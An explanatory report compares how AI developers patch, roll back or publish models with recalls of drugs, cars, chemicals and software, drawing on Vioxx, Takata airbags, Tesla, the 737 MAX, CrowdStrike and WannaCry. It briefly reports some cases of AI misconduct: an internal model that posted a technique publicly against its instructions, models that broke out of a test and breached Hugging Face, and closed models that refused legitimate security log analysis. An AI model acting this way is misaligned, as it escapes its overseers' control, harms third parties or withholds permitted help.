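# Updating, rolling back and releasing AI models compared with recalling physical products

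## Hosted models, published weights and physical products

When a maker of drugs, cars or chemicals finds a dangerous defect in a product it has already sold, it usually issues a recall and retrieves, repairs or replaces the units customers hold. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) can often respond more easily, because its customers send requests over the internet to a model on its servers. The company can change that model, return all users to an earlier version or cut off access within hours. But some AI developers also publish models as files for anyone to download, and nobody can retrieve the downloaded copies.

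Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable models of the day, know that they can correct many mistakes quickly after release. This might make them more or less careful before release than earlier manufacturers were. To judge which, the reader needs to know roughly what an AI model physically is and who has a copy.

### What a model is and how developers make one

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns to write, program, answer questions or handle images from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. These strengths are numbers called weights. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next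 attempt, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. No engineer chooses the individual values, and researchers still understand little of how they produce a given answer. A developer who discovers a defect therefore can't find and delete a faulty line of code, and has to train the model further or add safeguards around it.

The weights are also an ordinary computer file. OpenAI published two models in August 2025. The larger has 116.8 billion weights, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 240 years on one chip. The file is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough for a memory stick, and the model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

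Developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean the data, and may remove dangerous material. OpenAI, for example, filtered out hazardous knowledge about biology before it trained the gpt-oss models. Developers then pre-train the model, which gives it its general knowledge. Pre-training is expensive, and for a leading model it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The result is a "base model", which the developer adjusts in a shorter phase called post-training. The developer may train the model on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or reward good answers and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Much of a model's good behaviour comes from post-training. OpenAI used it to teach gpt-oss to refuse requests for illicit advice and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

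Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. One of those parts may be a classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them.

Safeguards therefore exist both inside and outside the weights. Refusal behavior is trained into the weights, so anyone who holds them can train it away. The classifier is separate from the weights and protects only as long as whoever runs the model keeps it switched on. Developers can patch a model in either place, a patch being a change made after release to remove a defect while the product stays in use. They can fine-tune a released model again without repeating pre-training, which is a large part of why correction can be cheap.

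### Who holds a working copy

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The developer holds the only copies and its own staff are the users. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early survey of how companies govern such use, defines the term in roughly this way. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead apply it to any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as engineering the next model or generating its training data, even if the public can use that model too. They chose this definition because a misaligned or compromised model in that position could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors. Switching the model off would not undo either kind of damage.

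Outsiders see little of how developers use AI models internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and submit quarterly summaries. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal deployment.

A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner. People use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Users receive the model's answers but no copy of the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API without giving them the weights. However, a rival can train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced capabilities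 even from models whose weights outsiders have never seen.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call these models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code. Everyone who has downloaded the weights, or received them from someone who has, holds a working copy and is responsible for its safeguards. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance for companies in which Microsoft and Nvidia make this point, noting that open-weight models often arrive as bare files, without the guardrails and security monitoring that frequently come with a hosted model.

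One model can be used in several of these ways at once. For instance, a company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can repair its own copy but not other people's copies.

### Four questions about a defect

For any product that turns out to be defective after release, four questions largely settle how bad the outcome will be:

1. How long does it take until someone notices the defect?
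2. How long does it take from then until someone decides to act?
3. What share of the units or users does the remedy reach?
4. What harm is left afterwards?

A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Suppose N units are in use and each does harm at an average rate of h per day. Someone notices after t₁ days and someone acts t₂ days later. The remedy reaches a share r of the units, and the rest stay in use for another L days. Call K the further harm that continues whatever happens to the units. Total harm is then

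H = hN(t₁ + t₂) + hN(1 − r)L + K

In an invented example, a defect injures one person a day across all units (hN = 1), and K is left out. If a car maker takes 200 days to notice the defect and another 100 to act, then reaches 70% of cars that would otherwise run for 2,000 more days, the total is 300 + 600 = 900 injuries. For a hosted model with the same 200 days to notice, one day to act and complete reach, the total is 201. For a published file that only a tenth of users ever replace, it is 201 + 1,800 = 2,001. Hosting removes nearly all of the delay in acting and all of the missed units, but it does not by itself shorten the 200 days before the defect is noticed. The formula assumes harm at a steady rate, which fits worn brakes better than a single catastrophic misuse, where the total may depend entirely on whether the event happens before or after the fix.

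The terms differ between real products. With a pill, noticing a problem can be the slow part, because a side effect may take years to appear and may look like ordinary illness. The decision to act involves the company and often a regulator, and recall procedures vary by product. Stock in a warehouse is easier to recover than a bottle in a bathroom cabinet. A recall cannot recover a dose that someone has already swallowed, and it does not undo the drug's effects on the body.

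Recalling a car is easier in one respect, because a repair makes it safe and the owner keeps it. The maker learns of the defect from crashes and complaints, which take time to form a pattern. Owners then traditionally have to bring the car to a workshop, and some never do.

With a hosted model, the developer can watch requests and answers as they pass through its servers, whereas a pill maker cannot watch its pills in use. The developer can also act within hours, though a firm with revenue at stake can hesitate over a faulty model for as long as over a faulty brake. Once it acts, the fix reaches every user. Bengio and colleagues name this as a difference from open-weight models, whose developers cannot guarantee that anyone adopts an update. The fix does not undo anything the model has already done in the world. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes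 a mild case involving an internally deployed model, which posted a new training technique to a public code repository against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the project had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure was harmless, even useful, but a leaked password would have spread in the same way.

For a downloaded weight file, the answer to the first question is mixed. More outsiders can inspect the model, so they may find a flaw sooner, but the developer can no longer see how people use it. The developer can decide quickly and publish a corrected version the same week. The third question is harder, because the new version reaches only those who choose to install it, and a person who wants the dangerous behaviour has reason to keep the old file. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department,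 states that developers who publish weights cannot rescind access to them. Sites that distribute models can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but copies already made keep working.

### Two opposed claims and a separate worry

The best-known statement of the view that fast correction permits caution is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. The company argues that AI progresses through a continuous series of systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It calls the practice of releasing a system, seeing how people use and misuse it, and improving the safeguards with that evidence iterative deployment.

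The limits of testing support this argument. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If so, a developer that waits until its tests are perfect may learn little by waiting. Defenders of this view have in mind cases like OpenAI's internal model, where limited, monitored use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then let a limited group back in. The case shows that this sequence is possible, though it is OpenAI's account of its own conduct and concerns a model that the public could not use.

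The opposing view is that easy correction encourages carelessness. It draws on two ideas from economics. Moral hazard is taking less care because others bear part of the harm, and risk compensation is taking less care because the activity has become safer. A developer that can quickly fix any fault has less reason to find faults early, particularly if the people harmed before the fix are not its shareholders.

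Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, collected several such reactions to OpenAI's post. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said that no other industry would be allowed to do this. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed by the company's later suggestion that it had been too cautious with GPT-2, an early language model released in 2019. He did not object to releasing in steps, and pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 that way and that many security experts thanked it at the time. He thought the suggestion shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone worried needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and the company will otherwise "just keep shipping". These criticisms are about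 a blog post and don't show how much testing OpenAI did before or after it.

Much of the disagreement is about how closely each release resembles the last. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that description. OpenAI itself wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on its intended approach to artificial general intelligence, that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans.

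The two claims could also both be true, since a firm could learn a great deal from each release and still test less before the next one. Distinguishing between them would require evidence on how developers use the time that easy correction saves them.

A separate worry is that some releases cannot be corrected at all, so neither claim about cheap fixes applies to them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because no one can revoke or update the weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its own gpt-oss models, writing that determined attackers could retrain them for harm and that it would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. It still published them, after retraining the larger one to test how dangerous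 it could make it. In July 2026, OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies in a letter supporting open-weight AI.

Nvidia's reply to the sceptics disputes how much it matters that published weights cannot be recalled, but does not dispute the fact itself. It argues that closed models can be misused too, and that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. A recent case supports this view. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face turned to open models that it could run itself. Axios presents the same breach as a live test of Amodei's argument, which is an odd fit because OpenAI was running the attacking models itself. Each side's position also matches its business, since Anthropic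 sells access to models that only it holds and Nvidia sells chips to those who run models.

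## Recalls of drugs, cars and chemicals

Makers of physical products have always been able to correct them only slowly and partially, so their record is the baseline for judging AI developers. That record is easiest to study for cars in the United States, because the law requires carmakers to report how many recalled vehicles they have repaired.

### From first signal to repair

A car recall usually starts with a series of similar crashes, complaints or warranty claims. The maker may investigate on its own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, also investigates. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis, so a case that takes the full time at both stages needs more than two years to reach a decision.

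Either the maker or NHTSA can decide that a recall is necessary. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, a guide for owners, a recall is necessary when a vehicle or part creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails to meet a minimum safety standard. The maker then has to repair it, replace it, refund the owner or, in rare cases, buy the vehicle back. Makers start many recalls themselves, sometimes because NHTSA is already investigating, and a maker that rejects a recall order can challenge it in court.

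The maker must then find the owners. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress, it must send them a first-class letter within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, even if no replacement part exists yet. The owner takes the car to a dealer, who repairs it for free. Each quarter the maker reports its completion rate, the share of affected vehicles it has repaired. NHTSA can order more letters but can't force owners to bring their cars in.

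In the European Union, national authorities can order car recalls, and since 2020 the European Commission can also order them across the whole Union.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order recalls of medical devices, vaccines and, since 2018, controlled substances such as opioids. For most other drugs it can only request a recall, but few companies refuse because the agency can also withdraw a drug's approval. A drug recall may extend to wholesalers, pharmacies or patients, depending on the danger. In the EU, national medicines agencies can order a drug off the market, and the European Commission can suspend or revoke an EU-wide licence.

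### How many units the remedy reaches

NHTSA puts the average completion rate at 65.8% for American vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. A car's age affects the rate most. Cars up to three years old reach about 87%, since their owners still visit dealers for servicing, whereas NHTSA (2018) gave an average of 56% for cars that were six to ten years old when recalled. Rates for individual recalls vary much more, from 0% to 100% in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, which covers recalls two years into their reporting. NHTSA warns against ranking makers by these figures because parts shortages delay some recalls.

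Many car owners never receive the recall letter. In older campaigns, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address every year, and one maker found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its notices. Other owners receive the letter but misunderstand it or mistake it for a scam. In one survey, about 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair.

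Recall notices have worked better when they came from someone other than the carmaker. Letters from state vehicle-registration departments produced two to three times the repair rate of makers' notices alone, and emails from a Virginia toll operator did eight to ten times better than other outreach. These results come from pilot schemes that often ran alongside other efforts, and NHTSA says the field lacks peer-reviewed research that could establish cause. Some makers can now fix certain faults remotely with a software update, which avoids a trip to the dealer but can't replace a physical part.

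Rates for other consumer goods are much lower. In data it presented in 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household products, put the figure at around 6% for units already in consumers' hands. One reason is that nobody keeps a register of who owns products such as toasters. The low figure probably overstates the remaining danger, because people throw away many cheap products without telling the manufacturer.

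### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. The next year, results from VIGOR, Merck's trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, showed that roughly 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that rofecoxib did not harm it. The trial had no placebo group, so its results alone could not show whether Merck was right.

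The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues tested that explanation in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). In the records of California patients who had taken this broad class of painkillers between 1999 and 2001, they found 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease. They compared the drugs each of these patients was taking with those taken by four similar patients without serious heart disease. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with celecoxib, a similar drug (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). For rofecoxib doses above 25 milligrams a day the ratio was 3.58, though the interval was wide (1.27 to 10.11). They found no protective effect from naproxen. The patients were not randomly assigned to drugs, so differences between them might explain part of the result.

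Randomised trials also found more heart attacks with rofecoxib. *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, describes a pooled analysis of Merck-sponsored trials, in which there were 52 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and 12 in the control groups. The excess did not vary significantly with dose or length of treatment. This does not fit well with the Californian finding on dose, but it also weakens the claim that the danger appeared only after 18 months of use.

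Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004, after another of its trials, this time against a placebo, found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events in patients taking the drug. The FDA did not order the withdrawal. FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study* attributes the decision partly to Graham's findings, which he had presented that August.

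Graham estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Spread evenly over the 64 months of sale, that is about 1,400 to 2,200 cases a month. At that rate, roughly 63,000 to 101,000 cases would have occurred in the 46 months between VIGOR's publication in November 2000 and the withdrawal. Sales were not even, and it is debatable whether VIGOR alone justified withdrawal. But by this estimate, most of the harm came after VIGOR, the first serious warning, and retrieving pills faster after the withdrawal would have prevented little of it.

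Merck's withdrawal of the drug reached nearly all patients because they needed refills and pharmacies stopped selling it. A daily pill resembles a hosted AI model in that users depend on the supplier continuing to provide it, so most use stops when the supplier withdraws it.

### Takata airbag inflators

A car lasts much longer than a packet of pills, and an airbag inflator stays in it until someone removes it. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate to inflate its airbags. Years of heat and moisture can degrade the propellant so that it burns too fast, bursts its metal housing and throws fragments into the car.

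BTW Media traces the Takata airbag recalls through regulators' and court records. In May 2004 an inflator ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama, and Honda and Takata treated it as an anomaly. More ruptures followed, and in November 2008 Honda recalled 3,940 cars on the theory that a manufacturing fault had affected a small group. By the end of 2011 its recalls covered more than a million vehicles. Four other car makers joined the recalls in 2013. Takata resisted a nationwide recall of driver-side inflators in November 2014 and did not acknowledge a national defect until May 2015. It later pleaded guilty to fraud, admitting that its employees had given car makers false or manipulated test data from about 2000.

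Repairs were slow at first. In November 2014 Honda and Toyota each said that they had repaired less than 6% of their recalled cars, and Takata warned that a wider recall would worsen a shortage of parts (Insurance Journal, 2014). By January 2020 makers had replaced 36 million of roughly 56 million inflators (Axios, 2020). That December John Buretta, the independent monitor appointed under NHTSA's settlement with Takata, estimated in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020) that the recall covered 67 million inflators in the United States. He estimated that makers had repaired "or otherwise accounted for" about 50 million, or three-quarters, a count that includes scrapped cars. The 67 million also includes about 6 million General Motors vehicles whose recall had not yet started. A 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office put completion at almost 80%, according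 to BTW Media.

Buretta put American deaths at 18 in 2020. The total had reached 28 by February 2026, according to NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning*, which told owners of about 225,000 unrepaired Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles to stop driving them. NHTSA reported a death in a 2006 Ford Ranger that was already under such a warning. More than 4.8 million unrepaired vehicles are still on American roads twelve years after the large recalls began, according to an unofficial count by the vehicle-history company CARFAX, cited by Dealership Guy. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.12 million American vehicles on the basis of long-term monitoring of inflators, according to Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*.

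The formula in the previous section assumed that each unit does harm at a steady rate. But Takata inflators get more dangerous with age, and the owners of old cars are the hardest to trace, so the inflators a recall misses are likely to be among the most dangerous.

Australia did better by barring unrepaired cars from registration, and reported 99.9% completion in 2021. Its count includes scrapped and stolen cars, as well as cars whose owners refused the repair, so the American figures are not directly comparable. But the policy put pressure on owners, which American recalls mostly don't do. NHTSA notes that a registration ban is hardest on poorer households with few other ways to travel.

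### Chemicals that stay in the environment

Some products can't be collected after release. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily chemicals that manufacturers put in electrical equipment, paints and sealants because they resist heat and hardly break down. Because they break down so slowly, they also stay in soil, river mud and animal fat for decades. In the 1930s, researchers linked them to illness in factory workers, and in 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported them in wildlife. Monsanto, the main American producer, stopped making them in 1977, and a federal ban on manufacture took effect in 1979.

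A production ban stops new PCBs from adding to the problem. The owner of a transformer can still drain and destroy the PCBs sealed inside it, but PCBs in a river mostly can't be recovered. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that General Electric's factories discharged as much as 1.3 million pounds of PCBs into the Hudson River before 1977. Dredging between 2009 and 2015 removed about 310,000 pounds, less than a quarter of that upper estimate.

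PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds used in non-stick coatings, stain-proof fabrics and firefighting foam, are similarly persistent. In 2000 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would phase out PFOS, one of the most widespread. Average PFOS levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% between 1999 and 2018, according to US government surveys. Withdrawing a substance can therefore sharply reduce people's exposure even when nobody can retrieve what has already been released. It helps less if manufacturers switch to close relatives of the old compound, as many did with PFAS.

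### What a recall costs the firm

If costly recalls make manufacturers careful, the costs should be large and investors should notice them. The direct costs can be large. BTW Media reports that Fiat Chrysler estimated its Takata-related costs at €414 million for 2016 alone. Takata's criminal sentence came to $1 billion, including $850 million to compensate car makers and $125 million for injured people. The company went into bankruptcy in June 2017.

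Economists try to measure the full loss with event studies. They estimate how a firm's shares normally move with the market, then add up the difference between actual and expected returns around the announcement:

CAR = Σ [Rₜ − (α + βMₜ)]

Rₜ is the return on the firm's shares on day t, Mₜ is the market's return that day, and α and β are estimated from an earlier, ordinary period. If a firm worth $10 billion has a cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −2%, investors have judged that the bad news reduced its value by $200 million.

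In 1985 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman measured how share prices responded to drug and car recalls. They found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of destroying or repairing the products, and that competitors' shares also fell. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988. After correcting what they saw as problems in the sample, they found little evidence that recalls moved share prices. Such disputes are hard to avoid because news of a defect may leak before the announcement, other company news may arrive in the same days, and a typical recall is small relative to the value of a large car maker.

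The financial damage from a recall is clearer in extreme cases. Merck's shares fell by about 27% on the day it withdrew Vioxx, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. But the share price also fell because Merck had lost the sales of a very profitable drug, which would have happened however those sales had ended. Fear of a recall is therefore probably a strong incentive to prevent defects that could destroy a product or a company, and a much weaker incentive to prevent routine faults.

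Expensive recalls also give firms a reason to deny or play down defects. Takata could avoid much of the cost as long as its customers believed its test data. A cheap remedy would have given it less reason to lie, though also less reason to test properly.

### Approval before sale

Recall costs are one reason for manufacturers to be careful. Some products also need official permission, and the rules vary widely between industries.

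| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | The company must show the FDA that the drug is safe and works, normally through controlled trials in people | The company needs a licence from the Commission or national agencies, on similar evidence |
| New car model | The maker certifies for itself that the car meets federal standards | A national authority must approve the model first |
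| New industrial chemical | The maker notifies the EPA at least 90 days before production; since 2016 the EPA must also make a finding on risk | The maker or importer must register safety data if it handles a tonne or more a year |

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 specifically banned PCBs but let about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stay on the market without new safety tests.

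Prior approval restrains even a firm that doesn't fear recalls, but its value depends on what the evidence can show. The FDA approved Vioxx on trials too small and too short to settle whether it posed a rare risk to the heart. Self-certification of cars depends on the honesty of the maker and its suppliers. NHTSA buys cars already on sale and tests them against the standards, but an airbag inflator that passes when new may become dangerous ten years later.

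Approval rules complicate any comparison between drugs and AI. A drug company runs years of trials largely because it can't legally sell the drug without them, so its caution is weak evidence of how the difficulty of recalls affects behaviour. American car makers are a better comparison. Like most AI developers, they decide for themselves when a product is ready, but their mistakes are much harder to correct.

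## Software fixes for cars, aircraft, medical devices and computers

Cars, airliners and hospital scanners now contain a great deal of software, and a maker can sometimes repair one by replacing code instead of a part. Some of these repairs are quick, but software doesn't guarantee a fast fix. One famous software fix took longer than many mechanical recalls, and in another case fast distribution caused the damage.

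### Tesla's remote recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must stay attentive and ready to take over. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It analysed 956 crashes and closed the investigation with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which set aside about half of them as unrelated or too poorly documented. The rest included at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role.

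Tesla agreed to a recall on 5 December 2023, 844 days after the investigation began. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the recall covered 2,031,220 cars, some built in 2012, and Tesla expected to start sending the new software on or shortly after 12 December, a week after agreeing to the recall. NHTSA did not have to approve the code first, although the two had discussed it in meetings over the previous seven weeks. Tesla stated that it disagreed with the agency's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

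The update reached a much larger share of cars than a dealer recall usually does. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 repaired cars, or 90%, for the first quarter of 2024, and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, for the end of 2025. The average American recall reaches about two-thirds of the affected cars.

It is less clear whether the update fixed the problem. In April 2024 the agency opened a second inquiry, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after finding 20 crashes in cars that had the new software. Its engineers also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when driver warnings began. The remedy included a simpler way to switch on Autopilot, meant to reduce confusion about which features were active, but this was off by default in cars already on the road. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) notes that owners had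 to find it in a menu and that drivers could switch it on or off while driving. The quarterly figures still include those cars as repaired.

Twenty crashes among about two million cars don't show that the update failed, because drivers may have crashed less often than before. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy. The formula in the first section assumed that a repaired unit does no further harm. If a remedy prevents only a share e of the harm, then r, the share of units it reaches, must be replaced by r × e. A remote update that reaches 98.8% of cars must therefore prevent at least two-thirds of the harm to do as well as an average dealer recall that fully fixes the cars it reaches.

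Remote updates also make it harder to tell a recall from routine maintenance. Tesla had separately sent out updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes. These updates were related to the crashes under investigation, and NHTSA asked why they were not part of the recall. If a manufacturer fixes a danger without announcing it, owners and regulators may never learn that it existed.

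Other remote fixes have satisfied NHTSA. In June 2026 it closed an investigation of power-steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas, after an update in 2025. It did so because complaints had fallen, according to The EV Report. In April 2026 it closed another investigation, into a feature that moves a parked car by phone, which covered about 2.59 million cars. Tesla had sent several updates and the incidents had caused only minor damage, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. NHTSA said, however, that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

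### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing could not send out new code for its 737 MAX airliner without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because American law requires the agency to approve changes to a certified aircraft design. The defect was in MCAS, a program that pushed the nose down at steep nose-up angles by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle, so one faulty reading could trigger it in normal flight. If the pilot corrected the movement with the trim switch and then released the switch, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later, and repeat this for as long as the reading stayed wrong.

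A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to fix the software. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX in the meantime. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after several other countries had already done so. The worldwide fleet was then 387 aircraft.

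The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted until 18 November 2020, just over 20 months. The new software compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can act only once each time the nose rises too steeply, and the pilot can always counter it with the control column alone.

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October 2020, and the FAA approved the design 32 days later. Most of the rest of the 20-month delay went into redesign and testing, including simulator sessions with airline crews, a week of certification flights and two audits of the code. Much of this work was needed only to satisfy the FAA, so the approval rule accounts for more of the delay than those 32 days, though nobody can say exactly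 how much.

The review also broadened the fix. Boeing first focused on when MCAS should switch on and reset. According to the FAA (2020), further analysis found an extremely unlikely computer failure that would have required pilots to react in time, and wiring that did not meet the rules on separation. Boeing then added a check between the two flight computers, and airlines had to move the wires. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. A faster review would probably have led to a narrower patch, though that might have been enough to prevent another accident like the first two.

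Airlines had to install the fix themselves. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the new software, the rewiring, a sensor test and a flight without passengers before an existing aircraft could return to service, and pilots needed new training. The European regulator, EASA, issued its own package of software, rewiring and training. Airlines could keep an unrepaired aircraft on the ground, but every aircraft that carried passengers again under these rules had been repaired.

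Grounding the planes was the fast part of the response, and it removed the danger. The slow approval that followed cost airlines and Boeing a great deal of money, but no more people died in crashes. The 132 days before the grounding were dangerous because the fix was unfinished and people were still flying. A slow approval rule is therefore much less dangerous when someone stops the product's use while the work goes on.

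### Approving changes before they exist

Medical software that reads scans may need regular retraining. In the United States, a maker normally needs new clearance from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For the most common type of clearance, the agency aims to finish its review within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a range of future changes along with the device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release the update. It also sets out the results a new version must achieve and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need another application to release an update that follows it.

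Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models if the new version finds at least as many bleeds as the old one on a separate set of scans and raises no more false alarms. If a version fails either test, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it needs to go back to the FDA.

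An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, which the FDA authorised with such a plan in February 2020. Congress gave the agency explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 such devices, most without a plan.

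The plans shorten the wait for approval while still requiring each update to pass a test, but they work best for changes the maker can foresee. For example, a plan could cover software that performs worse on a hospital's new scanner, but probably not an unexpected defect that requires a new design, as with MCAS.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of attack. The software runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files describing new threats. The company doesn't need outside approval for these files, and it has to send them quickly because attackers soon change their methods.

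At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update file for its security software "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file told the software to check a 21st piece of data, but the software received only 20. It tried to read beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automated checks had missed the mismatch. The crash affected 8.5 million devices, according to CRN's trade-press article *CrowdStrike*. Hospitals cancelled appointments, airlines cancelled flights and some television stations went off air.

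CrowdStrike rolled back the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download the good version. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and on encrypted machines they first needed a recovery key. By the evening of 24 July, the number of connected Windows machines running the program was more than 97% of its level a week before the fault. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives about 99% for 29 July. The number of connected machines normally varies by about 1%.

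Many customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's main program so that others would encounter any bugs first, but that setting did not apply to the threat files. The company could send these files to almost every customer within minutes, which allowed quick corrections but also spread the defect just as fast. CrowdStrike has since begun to release the files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

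### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that let an attacker run code on another computer over a network. The WannaCry attack began 59 days later, on 12 May. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it used this flaw to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Europol estimated that it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

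The attack's effects on England's National Health Service (NHS) are particularly well documented because the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, investigated them. It found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. NHS Digital, its technology body, had sent alerts in March and April telling trusts to install the patch. Most infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was already available.

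Some trusts could not install the patch on every machine, because equipment such as MRI scanners can have Windows built in and sometimes only the supplier can update it. Others were slow to act on the alerts. Hospitals also have good reason to test an update before installing it, since it may break software their doctors depend on, as CrowdStrike's customers later found. Still, a free patch had been available for most of the infected machines for two months.

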